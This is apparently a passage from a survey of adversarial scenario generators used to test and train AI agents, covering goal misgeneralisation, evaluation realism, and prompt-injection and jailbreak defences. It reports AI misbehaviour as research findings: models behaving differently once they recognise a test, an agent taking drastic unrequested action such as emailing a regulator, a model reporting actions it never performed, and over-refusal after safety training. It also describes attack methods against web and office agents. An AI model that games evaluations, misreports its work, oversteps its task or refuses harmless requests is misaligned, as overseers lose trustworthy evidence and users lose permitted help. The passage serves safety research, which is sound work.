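Unlike an investigator, a generator rewarded for regret does not need someone to describe the behaviour first, as long as the reward function scores that behaviour badly. This makes the generator a candidate for finding goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that only resembled the intended one in training.

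Suppose the office agent is trained to archive finished projects, and the finished project is nearly always the oldest folder. Archiving the oldest folder is then a proxy goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a situation distinguishing when some policy that is perfect for the proxy scores more than a set amount, C, below the best possible score on the true goal. An example is a situation where the oldest folder belongs to a project that is still active. In a non-distinguishing situation, every policy that is perfect for the proxy is also perfect for the true goal, so training there can never correct the mistake.

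Their first theorem concerns ordinary training on a fixed mix of situations, with scores from 0 to 1. Training is never perfect, so the theorem allows it to stop at any policy within ε of the best average score. If distinguishing situations make up no more than ε of the mix, training could stop at a policy that pursues the proxy. With ε at 1% and one distinguishing situation in 1,000, ignoring the true goal lowers the average score by at most 0.001, well within the tolerance. If such situations make up all of deployment and C is 0.9, the same policy loses more than 0.9. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible.

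The second theorem is that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its score is within ε of the best achievable under any mix of the same situations. The agent is assumed to see everything about its situation, so a single policy could do the best thing in each, and the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that has regret of at most ε in every situation, so its average regret is also at most ε, however often each situation comes up.

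This guarantee holds only if deployment contains no situations that the generator couldn't have chosen, and if the reward is correct in the rare ones. If the agent can't observe everything, the bound has to allow for regret that no policy could avoid. The bound also weakens in proportion to how far the generator falls short of finding the highest regret. As with PAIRED's theorem, nothing shows that training will reach a policy with this guarantee.

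Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid worlds, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. One was the corner task described earlier. In the dish task, a mouse looked for cheese that usually lay on a dish, and in the key task it collected keys to open chests. Domain randomisation needed about 10% distinguishing levels to avoid the wrong goal in the corner and key tasks, but only 1% in the dish task. With exact regret, ACCEL, which edits stored levels, avoided the wrong goal in all three tasks at every non-zero share tested.

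Exact regret came from a program that solved each maze, and nothing similar exists for an office agent. The practical version, like MaxMC, estimated regret from the best score the agent had ever achieved on that level, which explains the poor result in the key task mentioned earlier. Training levels usually had three keys and ten chests, so gathering every key was sensible. The rare levels had ten keys and three chests, and an agent was unlikely to score highly on them by chance. Its best score therefore stayed low, which kept the estimated regret low. The error harmed ACCEL more than robust PLR, apparently because ACCEL had more freedom to reshape the levels in response to wrong estimates.

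The methods also failed when the original mix contained no distinguishing levels. Replay can only store levels that random drawing has produced, and in the main experiments ACCEL's edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that could, ACCEL was able to prevent the wrong goal even from such a mix. For the office agent, the generator would need to be able to change a folder's age separately from its project's status.

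### Paying for ambiguous verdicts

Whether the mouse reached the cheese can be checked directly, but judging whether a reply encourages self-harm or supports a falsehood requires a rubric. A generator can then earn its reward from cases where the rubric is unclear.

One of Li and colleagues' rubrics was whether a reply supports the claim that a vampire's bite turns its victim into a vampire. The investigator wrote a passage in the voice of someone who had just been bitten, and the target continued it with a description of the transformation. The reply supports the claim, but only within what reads as fiction, so few people would call it a hallucination. Another prompt was a question about how matadors provoke bulls, and the target replied that the cape's colour helps make the bull charge, which is a real misconception. Li and colleagues present both replies as elicited hallucinations.

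A generator can get more reward from ambiguous cases than from real failures. Suppose the judge checks whether the office agent deleted something the user would have wanted to keep. One request leads the agent to delete a needed contract 1% of the time, for an average reward of 0.01. Another always leads it to delete an old duplicate, which the judge labels unsafe in 40% of runs, for an average reward of 0.4. The generator will concentrate on duplicates, and their advantage will grow as the agent becomes safer. Chowdhury and colleagues observed the same tendency, especially for behaviours that are hard to elicit. For example, their first judge for self-harm counted advice to apply ice to the skin as an instance of that behaviour.

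Stricter scoring helps only partly. Burzyński and colleagues counted a reply as a success only if it met every criterion in a detailed rubric, yet different judge models agreed on 77.7–89.6% of verdicts. The same judge, run twice, gave the same verdict only 92.9% of the time. One judge was also a target, and it tended to score its own replies higher than other judges did, which is a reason to treat Li and colleagues' self-judged results with caution.

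To fix this, Chowdhury and colleagues turned each rubric into a series of yes-or-no questions and corrected it over several rounds. In each round, a person labelled transcripts that the search had found, and a language model revised the rubric wherever the judge disagreed with the person, until their answers matched consistently. Labelling these transcripts makes sense because that is where the loopholes show up. But a generator that keeps training against the corrected rubric may find another loophole. The process also needs people who agree on the answer, and Schwettmann notes that they often don't, even on what counts as sycophancy.

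Another option is to check the same reply a second way. In their work on harmful requests, Li and colleagues at first rewarded the investigator when the target began its reply by agreeing to help. A target can agree and then write something harmless, so they added a judge to assess whether the reply was harmful. Anthropic's Bloom, the testing tool that *BLOOM-WILT* extends, counts a run only if the judge scores it at least 7 out of 10. The threshold keeps weak cases out of the reported rate, but a generator trained on the same threshold would still be rewarded for a doubtful case that scores 7.

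PropensityBench avoids the problem by specifying the forbidden tool before the run begins. A developer could do the same for the office agent by listing in each scenario the files the user still needs, so that a program can check whether any are missing. The generator would then get no reward when the agent deletes the old duplicate, but it would also get none when the agent deletes a needed file that the list left out.

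## How are generated scenarios kept realistic?

A generator can earn reward for situations that no deployed agent will ever meet, even if the judge makes no mistakes. For example, the office agent might delete the contracts folder when 400 colleagues email it in the same second, but fixing that failure wouldn't help anyone.

Realism can mean that a scenario could happen, that it comes up about as often in testing as in real use, or that the agent can't tell it from real use. A scenario can be realistic in one way but not another. A forged email from the chief executive could arrive, but if half the emails in a test are forged, forgeries are more common than in real use. The agent may also recognise an ordinary request as a test because the mailbox belongs to "Jane Doe" of "Example Ltd".

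How realistic the scenarios must be depends on their purpose. A scenario that could happen is enough for finding and fixing a fault. To estimate how often the agent will fail, the developer also needs to account for how often each kind of scenario occurs in real use. If the agent behaves well in a test because it recognises the test, the result is weak evidence of how it will behave in real use.

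### Ruling out impossible scenarios

The simplest safeguard is to limit what the generator may change, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red. In driving, according to *SPHINX* (2026), a scenario has to be physically feasible, make sense as traffic and run in the simulator. Such limits also make the generator miss some failures. For example, a generator that can only write emails will never expose an office agent that deletes the wrong folder when someone changes the drive's permissions halfway through a task.

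Developers can also check each scenario and reject the broken ones. *CUA-Gym* (2026), which builds practice tasks for agents that operate computers, prepares two versions of every task, one at its starting point and one already solved. A separate model writes the checking script from the task description, without seeing the setup code. The script must give 1 to the solved version and 0 to the starting one. This catches tasks whose description and setup don't match, and tasks that an agent could pass by doing nothing.

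For the office agent, the solved version would be a mailbox with the right folder deleted and everything else in place. But these two checks would not show whether the script detects a wrongly deleted contract. To test that, the developer would need a third version with the contract already deleted. Rejection also discards any scenario for which nobody can produce a solved version, including hard but possible ones.

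### Rewarding likely paths to failure

A possible scenario can still be absurdly improbable. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, point out that in many settings a failure is almost always reachable, because an oncoming car can swerve into the lane at the last moment. Their method therefore looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure. At every time step, the search chooses a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or another pilot's turn, and a statistical model gives the probability of that disturbance. The reward has three parts:

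- a fixed bonus R, if the run ends in a failure
- −(miss distance), if the run ends without one
- log(probability of the disturbance), at every earlier step

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the third part favours sequences that are likely as a whole. If the bonus is large enough, the search first finds a failure and then looks for a more likely one. The miss distance measures how close a run came to failing, so the search can learn from runs before it finds its first failure.

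Suppose the office agent deletes the wrong folder when two folders have similar names, the request is hurried and the search tool is slow. These conditions are independent and each has a probability of one in ten, so the natural logarithms of their probabilities add up to −6.9. If a single bizarre email with a probability of one in 10,000 can also cause the deletion, the logarithm of its probability is −9.2. Both paths earn the bonus, so the more likely combination of ordinary events scores higher.

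Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when aircraft are on course to collide. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They looked for failures using Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible choices and runs more simulations on the branches that have scored well. The search controlled what the pilots did when they were not following the system's instructions.

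The search found near-collisions from 18 of 100 starting situations with two aircraft and 25 of 100 with three. In the two-aircraft case, random sampling found none in the same computing time. The starting situations were already likely to lead to trouble and the search then steered the pilots towards it, so the 18% is not a collision rate.

The three-aircraft search exposed a real weakness. The aircraft coordinated in pairs, so all three could receive conflicting messages and none would get out of the way. The system's developers already knew of the problem and were working on it. Other failures occurred only if pilots began by flying against their instructions, which they rarely do. The statistical model also left out the traffic alerts that pilots receive before an instruction, so Lee and colleagues believe some sudden manoeuvres are even rarer than the model implied.

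A second version of the method looks for failures in one system that another system avoids. Out of 2,700 starting situations, it found 10 in which only ACAS X failed and 22 in which only its predecessor, TCAS, failed. The comparison system serves a similar purpose to PAIRED's antagonist by showing that the collision could have been avoided.

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) replaced the tree search with deep reinforcement learning, which found more probable failures and did so more efficiently. Both versions give every failure the same bonus, so a likely scrape scores higher than a rarer fatal crash. To prioritize severe failures, a developer would have to define failure more narrowly or give worse outcomes a larger bonus.

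The KL penalty can't replace this statistical model, because a language model can assign high probability to a fluent email about an unheard-of emergency, even though such an email almost never reaches a real inbox.

### Recovering the real failure rate

A generator that makes hazards common also makes failures look common. Suppose a hazard occurs in 0.1% of the office agent's real episodes, the generator raises that to 20%, and the agent fails in 10% of the episodes with the hazard and in no others. The failure rate in testing is 20% × 10% = 2%. Importance weighting, which Uesato and colleagues used in their driving and humanoid tests, corrects this by multiplying each result by a weight:

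weight = probability in real use / probability under the generator

For the hazard, the weight is 0.1% / 20% = 0.005, so the corrected failure rate is 2% × 0.005 = 0.01%. Ordinary testing would eventually find the same rate, 0.1% × 10%. But in 10,000 episodes, the generator produces about 200 failures and ordinary testing about one. Ordinary testing would need around two million episodes to measure the rate as precisely.

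The correction works only if the generator sometimes produces every kind of situation in which the agent can fail. If it never writes emails in Portuguese, reweighting can't account for the failures those emails cause. Producing a situation too rarely is nearly as bad. Suppose a second hazard occurs in 1% of real episodes but only 0.01% of generated ones, so its weight is 100. It then appears on average once in 10,000 generated episodes. If the agent fails that one time, the estimated failure rate rises by one percentage point, and if the hazard doesn't appear, the estimate misses it.

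### Training traffic to test a car

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a generator to make such estimates precise. It controls the traffic around a self-driving car. These vehicles normally behave as a model of real driving data predicts, but at each moment a neural network sets the probability that the most dangerous nearby vehicle makes a hostile manoeuvre, such as cutting in. That vehicle's other manoeuvres keep their natural probabilities relative to one another, and the remaining vehicles follow the driving model.

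The reward is zero unless the car crashes. The penalty for a crash is larger when its result will need a large weight, because a few heavily weighted crashes make the estimate unreliable. The generator therefore learns to make crashes common in testing while roughly preserving which kinds of crash are more likely in real traffic. When Feng and colleagues rewarded a generator for every crash, three vehicles worked together to encircle the car. This was useful for finding a weakness but did not represent ordinary traffic.

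Most driving contains no danger, so ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress on the crash-finding task. Feng and colleagues developed dense reinforcement learning, which removes every time step when no crash is imminent and joins up the rest. This discarded 99.3% of the time steps, and the generator was then able to learn.

| Simulated highway test, two lanes, 400 metres | Natural traffic | Trained traffic |
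|---|---|---|
| Crashes before weighting | 1 in 6.3 million runs | 1 in 310 runs |
| Runs needed to estimate the crash rate to within about 30% | 190 million | 91,000 |

After weighting, crash rates in trained traffic matched those in natural traffic, including the rates for different types of crash. The roughly 2,100-fold speed-up does not account for training the generator, but the same generator also worked on a second driving system without retraining.

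Feng and colleagues then put a real car on two test tracks and had it respond to virtual traffic. Their estimates reached the same precision after 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, where natural traffic would have required more than 20 million runs on each. Nobody could drive that many runs to check the estimates, so the evidence that the method is unbiased comes mainly from the simulations.

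The generator varies only the traffic and the road layout, so it cannot reveal crashes caused by heavy rain. It also makes only one vehicle hostile at a time, so crashes that need two drivers to act unusually at the same moment would remain almost as rare in testing as on the road.

The developer of an office agent has no equivalent of traffic data for emails. Company records might give rough frequencies, such as the share of deletion requests that come from outside the company, but they can hardly show how likely a particular email is. Past frequencies are also a poor guide to attacks, because an attacker who finds an email that works can send it to everyone, whereas other drivers don't study a car's software to find the manoeuvre that defeats it.

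### Learning the wrong odds

If the generated scenarios are skewed, a developer can correct the measured failure rate afterwards, but an agent trained on them may have learned the wrong odds. Suppose urgent wording is ten times as common in hostile emails as in genuine ones. If half of the training emails are hostile, 91% of the urgent ones are hostile, and the agent learns to distrust urgency. If only one real email in 1,000 is hostile, about 1% of the urgent ones are. An agent that refused every urgent email would then refuse about 100 genuine requests for every hostile one it stopped.

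Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call this curriculum-induced covariate shift. The shift matters only when the agent has to act on something it can't observe. If the office agent could verify every sender, it could trust the genuine emails no matter how many hostile ones it had seen in training. The researchers' example is black ice, which a car can't see in advance. A generator that puts ice everywhere could teach the car to drive very slowly on dry roads.

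The first test of the problem was a game where the agent crosses up to eight rooms and then eats an apple or a banana. The apple is correct 70% of the time and gives a reward of 3 when correct, while the banana is correct 30% of the time and gives a reward of 10. Always choosing the banana is best, with an average reward of 3.0 against 2.1 for the apple. Robust PLR, which trains on stored high-regret levels, kept switching which fruit was correct, and its agent did worse than one trained on random levels.

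One remedy is to let the generator choose the rooms but sample which fruit is correct at its real frequency. This worked well in the fruit game, where the fruit affects only the final reward. In driving, it would give the agent little practice on ice, because ice is rare.

Jiang and colleagues' solution, SAMPLR, lets the generator choose icy roads but trains the car on consequences that follow the real odds. Each training step goes as follows:

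1. The car reaches some point on a track that the generator selected, perhaps because it is icy.
2. A second simulator copies the car's exact position and speed, then redraws the ice. It uses the real frequency of ice, updated by what the car has experienced so far on this track.
3. The car's chosen action runs in the second simulator, and the car learns from the result.
4. The action also runs on the original track, which takes the car to its next situation.

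A generator could send the office agent many suspicious emails, but the training system would randomly reassign whether each sender was honest, using the real odds for an email like that. The agent would get plenty of practice with suspicious emails and still learn that most of them are genuine.

Jiang and colleagues trained cars in a world where about 6% of the road was icy on average, then tested them on copies of Formula One tracks. They did ten training runs for each method.

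| Ice on the test tracks | Random levels | Robust PLR | Robust PLR, ice at real frequency | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real frequency | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR did as well as the simpler remedy under normal conditions and clearly better on icy tracks, although no method handled 80% ice. Ordinary robust PLR did worst throughout because it showed the car less ice than random selection did, not because it made the car too cautious. It probably showed less ice because scores are higher on dry tracks and regret rises with score. A generator could therefore make an office agent too trusting as well as too cautious.

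SAMPLR needs a simulator that can be reset to an exact state, and it needs the real-world frequencies of the events being simulated. For an email agent, the mailbox is easy to copy, but estimating how likely a sender is to be honest, given everything the agent has read so far, would take a good model of real correspondence.

An agent that learns the right odds must also accept some failures. If 1% of urgent deletion requests are hostile and the agent can't tell which, refusing them all is worthwhile only if a wrong deletion does more than 99 times as much harm as a needless refusal.

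### Models that recognise tests

A language model can often tell a test from real use even when the scenario could really happen and appears at a realistic frequency. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of real conversations and asked which were which. Given one of each, a model would rate the test as more test-like 76–89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each family of closed models, the newest did best. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applied a simple classifier to the internal activity of six models and found the same distinction in all of them.

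A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In a talk titled *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, described experiments that directly altered this recognition. Suppressing it increased covert harmful behaviour, and strengthening it reduced that behaviour. Hobbhahn cautioned that questions about causation remained. A model might also behave worse in a test because it believes that nothing in a simulation has consequences.

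Training seems to make agents more likely to recognise that they are being tested. In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) compared two versions of an open model that differed only in about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning, and the version with more training mentioned being tested roughly twice as often. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, the rate for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on one set of test scenarios rose from 20% to 80% during training, which included scenarios that closely resembled the test set. This is a particular risk for learned generators, because an agent that trains on a generator's scenarios may learn to recognise the generator's style as well as to behave safely.

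*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) separates clues in the environment that a scenario is a test from clues in the task itself. The researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute used Petri, an Anthropic tool in which an auditor model plays the user and invents the results of the target model's tool calls. They recreated a real coding assistant's instructions and tools in this setup. On ordinary coding tasks, the best of the tested models could then tell simulated sessions from real ones only 62% of the time. When the task offered a chance to sabotage safety research, every model tested this way still judged the simulated sessions more test-like than real ones.

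Better simulation can't fully remove clues that come from the scenario's premise. A model may reasonably suspect a test when it gets an opportunity that almost never arises in real work. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage, but they acknowledge that a model might hold back until it was confident it wouldn't be caught.

### Making tests harder to recognise

Researchers often measure realism by showing the target model a test and a real transcript, and counting how often it picks the test as the more realistic. This realism win rate would be 50% if the model couldn't tell them apart. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. The average win rate in tests for cheating rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of cheating did not change significantly. Some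 behaviour may therefore depend little on whether the model recognises the test.

In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026), the auditor drafted four versions of each move. A copy of the target model criticised each draft, the auditor revised it twice, and the copy chose the version that looked most like real use.

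| Target model | Win rate before | Win rate after | Concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

The scenarios were still easy to recognise as tests, especially for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and even these figures may overstate their realism. *Measuring eval awareness the realism win rate is fragile* reports that models rate whichever transcript comes second as more realistic, and that win rates imply much more realism than the same models' ratings of each transcript on its own.

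Realism can hide failures, as it did with GPT-5.5. In the original tests, much of the model's concerning behaviour was drastic action nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. It did this when it had found documented wrongdoing, had been bluntly ordered to stand down and could reach no one else. The more realistic tests never combined those conditions, so the behaviour disappeared from the results even though the model had not changed. The same tests brought out different failures in the Claude models. Sonnet 4.6 went along with harm hidden in routine work, and Opus 4.8 reported actions it had not performed.

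Ahlqvist and colleagues also used a similar amount of compute for longer tests with several branches. The worst branch showed more concerning behaviour than the refined tests but was much less realistic. They suggest favouring more attempts when the aim is to find as many failures as possible, and more realism when the worry is that a model is behaving well only because it is being tested.

### Training a generator to pass as real

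Petri's auditor is a prompted model, but developers can also train a generator to be hard to recognise. They pair it with a discriminator, which is a model that learns to tell generated text from real text, and reward the generator for fooling it. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, trained UserLM-2.0 this way to play the user in conversations with an assistant:

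reward = quality × (coverage + naturalness + ending)

Quality is 0 if the simulated user copies out its instructions, repeats itself or starts talking like the assistant, so an invalid conversation gets no reward. Coverage is the share of the user's requirements that come up in the conversation. Naturalness is 1 if the discriminator rates the user's messages as probably real. The last term rewards ending the conversation once all the requirements have come up and penalises ending it too early.

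When the discriminator stayed fixed, the generator learned to fool it within 75 training steps by writing much longer messages over fewer turns. Gul and colleagues therefore retrained the discriminator every 25 steps on both recent and older conversations. *DIAL* (2025) also alternates between training the two models, but it trains each new discriminator only on conversations from the latest generator.

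UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator. A valid conversation had to cover at least 80% of the requirements and fool at least one of three detectors. Fooling only one detector is a fairly lenient standard for naturalness. GPT-5.6-Sol, prompted to act as a user, stayed on task but passed the naturalness test only 10.2% of the time.

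*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to judge whether a reply could have come from a particular user. Gul and colleagues found such judges unreliable for encouraging natural behaviour, so the case for using one may depend on whether the generator imitates one known person or users in general.

These generators learn to imitate ordinary users and are not rewarded for making the assistant fail. Adding a reward for failures would lead the generator to write more messages that ordinary users seldom send, and a strict discriminator would penalise those messages. The office agent's generator might then stop writing the strange but realistic emails that cause deletions. The discriminator is also a stand-in for the target agent, which may detect things the discriminator misses.

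Another approach starts from real records. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) takes public coding sessions in which nothing had gone wrong and has an auditor continue them. The agent being tested sees a real history, which an auditor would struggle to invent. But the test can only start from recorded situations, so it may miss failures that depend on an unusual history.

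Developers could also try to train models to behave the same way whether or not they recognise a test. *Eval Cooperativeness Mitigates Evaluation Gaming in LLMs* describes doing this, partly by fine-tuning models on synthetic documents about cooperating with evaluators. In several experiments, this closed 70–100% of the gap between behaviour in tests and in deployment. To confirm that the training had worked on a new model, a developer would still need tests that the model did not recognise, or records of its behaviour in real use.

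## How do the failures found get back into the agent's training?

Suppose the generator finds 500 emails that make the office agent delete the contracts folder when the user only wanted a summary of unread mail. The developer can collect correct responses to those emails and train the agent to imitate them. The developer can also have the agent retry the tasks and use reinforcement learning to train it on its successes and failures. A third option is to keep training the generator alongside the agent, so that it finds new attacks as the old ones stop working. Many systems combine these methods.

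### Imitating a correct response

Imitation uses supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of each word and tool call in a recorded example. These examples are easy to make for prompt injection. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes running the agent without the malicious text, recording its actions, and training it to take the same actions when the text is there. This works only if the developer can remove the cause of the failure. If the office agent deletes the wrong folder because two folders have similar names, there is no clean run to record, so a person or a stronger model has to demonstrate the right action.

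### Reinforcing the agent's own attempts

The agent can practise on the collected cases with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that needs no correct answers to copy. But a good generator collects cases that the agent nearly always fails, so all the attempts in most groups fail and GRPO produces no update from them.

Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *CHASE* with jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get a model to help with something it should refuse. Their eight-billion-parameter Llama model refused most of about 800 openly harmful requests and complied with most of about 800 rewritten ones from their generator, so the attempts within a group usually scored much the same. Reinforcement still raised its refusal rate on the rewritten requests from 0% to 48%. The researchers then sampled many replies to each request, kept the best refusal, and fine-tuned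 the model to imitate those refusals along with ordinary helpful answers, which made it refuse harmful requests more consistently.

The hardened model answered all 100 ordinary requests in one test, but only 44.4% of those in XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful. It answered only 8% of the XSTest requests about safe contexts such as games and fiction. The reward probably contributed, because during reinforcement learning the model saw only harmful requests and earned 0 for complying and at least 0.55 for refusing. Nothing at that stage discouraged it from refusing too much.

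### Why refusing everything should earn nothing

Refusal is usually the right answer to a jailbreak, because the user is the attacker. In indirect prompt injection the user's request is legitimate, and an agent that drops it has failed even if it has done no harm. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, therefore reward their agent only when it is both safe and useful. They first collect successful attacks on a frozen model, then train the agent on them by reinforcement. In its simplest form, the defence reward is:

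reward = 1 if the agent completes the user's task and not the harmful one, otherwise 0

| What the office agent does | Reward for resisting only | Half for resisting, half for the task | Reward for both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises the mail and keeps the contracts | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Refuses to open the mailbox | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Summarises the mail and deletes the contracts | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
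| Deletes the contracts without a summary | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that always refuses gets full marks under the first rule, half marks under the second and nothing under the third. An agent that completes its task but also does what the attacker wants, which is a common failure, gets nothing under the third rule either. In *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a nine-billion-parameter Qwen agent completed 61.1% of its tasks under attack, but only 39.6% without also doing what the attacker wanted.

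The joint reward has its own drawback, since it scores a harmless refusal the same as a deletion. An agent with a 1% chance of finishing safely and a 99% chance of deleting the contracts would still earn a higher expected reward by trying than by refusing. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by giving 1 for safe completion, −0.2 for a harmless failure and −1 for any successful attack. Attempting a task then beats refusing it only if the chance of safe completion is more than two-thirds of the chance of a successful attack.

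The joint reward does not help an agent that already refuses everything, because all its attempts score zero and GRPO has no differences in score to train on. *PIPETTE* also warns that a single score for a whole attempt does not show which step went wrong, so an agent can still learn to give up whenever something looks suspicious.

### ARLAS and its population of attackers

A fixed collection of attacks becomes less useful as training succeeds. Once the office agent resists all 500 emails, every attempt scores 1 and the updates stop. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) built a system called ARLAS that keeps producing new attacks by training a generator and a web agent together.

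The agent performs small tasks on simplified web pages and holds invented private data, such as a password. At every step, the generator adds text to the page to try to make the agent reveal the data, and a program searches the agent's tool calls for it. If any of the data appears, the episode ends, and the generator gets 1 and the agent gets −1. If the agent completes the task first, it gets 1 and the generator gets −1. Both get −1 if the agent fails or runs out of steps, so neither benefits if the agent stalls or the generator merely disrupts the task.

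At first, neither model succeeded often enough to learn efficiently. Wang and colleagues therefore had larger models play 10,000 episodes, and trained each smaller model to imitate the episodes its role had won. They then switched both to GRPO.

Two models that train only against each other's latest version can end up repeating the same strategies. The agent might learn to resist fake security warnings, then forget how while it learns to resist polite requests, and the generator can then return to fake warnings. ARLAS instead trains the agent against a version of the generator drawn at random from all those saved so far. The generator trains only against the newest agent, so it isn't rewarded for attacks that work only on older ones.

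On web tasks the models had not seen, agents from later in training leaked less to any given generator, and later generators extracted more from any given agent. But when Wang and colleagues paired models from the same stage of training, leaks became more common as training went on, because the generator was improving faster than the agent.

They then tested the agents on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office tasks, which neither model had trained on.

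| Gemma 3 agent, 12 billion parameters | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.3% | 24.4% |
| ARLAS | 5.4% | 25.8% |
| ARLAS without earlier attackers | 6.6% | 23.5% |
| Agent trained against a prompted attacker | 6.5% | 25.7% |
| Agent trained on tasks without attacks | 8.0% | 21.4% |
| SPAG, an earlier self-play method | 5.4% | 26.2% |

The improvement is small. A second agent, built on Qwen3, went from 1.6% to 1.4%. These agents completed only about a quarter to a third of their tasks, so some attacks may have failed because the agent could not carry out the attacker's instructions either. That would leave little room for a defence to improve the result. Wang and colleagues conclude that the population of attackers is critical. Removing it made ARLAS worse, but SPAG matched ARLAS without a population of attackers.

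### One model in both roles

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a single model as both attacker and defender, using a method called Self-RedTeam. The model first rewrites a seed request as an attack, then answers the attack without seeing the reasoning behind it. A judge model labels whether the request and the reply were harmful and whether the reply was a refusal. Training on both roles updates the same weights. Because the roles have opposing rewards, Liu and colleagues normalise the advantages separately for each role, a step they found critical.

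Half of the 26,000 seeds are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as writing a program that reads public government files rather than one that deletes government files. The attacking role earns a reward for getting the model to give a harmful reply or refuse a harmless request. It also earns a reward for not changing whether the seed is harmful.

The defending role gains or loses points depending on whether its reply is harmless and whether it refuses appropriately. If each part is worth 1 point, a model that refuses everything scores 2 on harmful requests and 0 on harmless ones, for an average of 1. A model that refuses only the harmful requests scores 2 on both, so blanket refusal earns half the available points.

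Liu and colleagues also prove that, at a Nash equilibrium of a simpler version of the game, no prompt produces a reply that the judge considers harmful. In this version, the judge scores harmful replies below zero and plain refusals at exactly zero. The attacker tries to lower the score and the defender tries to raise it. The average score at equilibrium cannot be negative, because the defender could switch to refusing everything and get zero. No single prompt can lead to a negative score either, because the attacker could then do better by sending only that prompt.

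As with PAIRED's theorem, nothing shows that training reaches an equilibrium, and the guarantee depends on how accurate the judge is. A model that refuses everything would also satisfy the guarantee, because if the attacker sent only harmful requests and the defender always refused, neither could gain by changing. This is why the harmless seeds matter so much in practice.

The following results are for a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues mixed in ordinary examples, which are harmless requests with the original model's answers, to preserve the model's conversational ability.

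| Training | Harmful replies, WildGuardTest attacks | Harmful replies, WildJailbreak attacks | Suspicious but harmless requests answered | Win rate against GPT-4o in ordinary conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 74.2% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Fixed attacks, with ordinary examples | 12.2% | 50.5% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Self-play, with ordinary examples | 8.0% | 37.2% | 96.9% | 38.1% |
| Self-play alone | 5.4% | 27.2% | 95.5% | 21.0% |

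Self-play clearly beat training on fixed attacks. The model trained on fixed attacks quickly became almost perfectly harmless during training, but this did not carry over to new attacks. Leaving the ordinary examples out of self-play made the model even safer but much worse at conversation. The self-play model remained vulnerable to some attackers that were not part of its training. One multi-turn attacker succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%.

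An attacker trained against an unchanging model used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, whereas under self-play no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks. Training with freshly generated attacks was 44–48% slower than training with fixed ones, a modest slowdown given the improvement.

Liu and colleagues also trained the same Llama model as Markasserithodi and colleagues. It answered 92.4% of XSTest's safe requests before training and 94.9% afterwards, compared with 44.4% for CHASE. The two teams used different judging procedures, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Private reasoning before each reply seems to have helped. In another test, Llama models trained without it answered 52.8% of suspicious but harmless requests, compared with 93.6% for those trained with it.

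### The loop behind the Atlas browser

By December 2025, OpenAI was running a loop of this kind for a commercial product, its Atlas browser agent. The attacker is trained with reinforcement learning and tries each attack in a simulator before committing to it. When it finds a new class of successful attack, OpenAI trains an updated agent against its best attacker, focusing on the attacks that currently work. One such discovery led to a retrained agent, which OpenAI had already released to all Atlas users when it described the process.

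OpenAI chose reinforcement learning for the attacker partly because the harmful tasks are long and success is clear only at the end. The attacker could steer the agent through harmful workflows of tens or even hundreds of steps. It also found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports.

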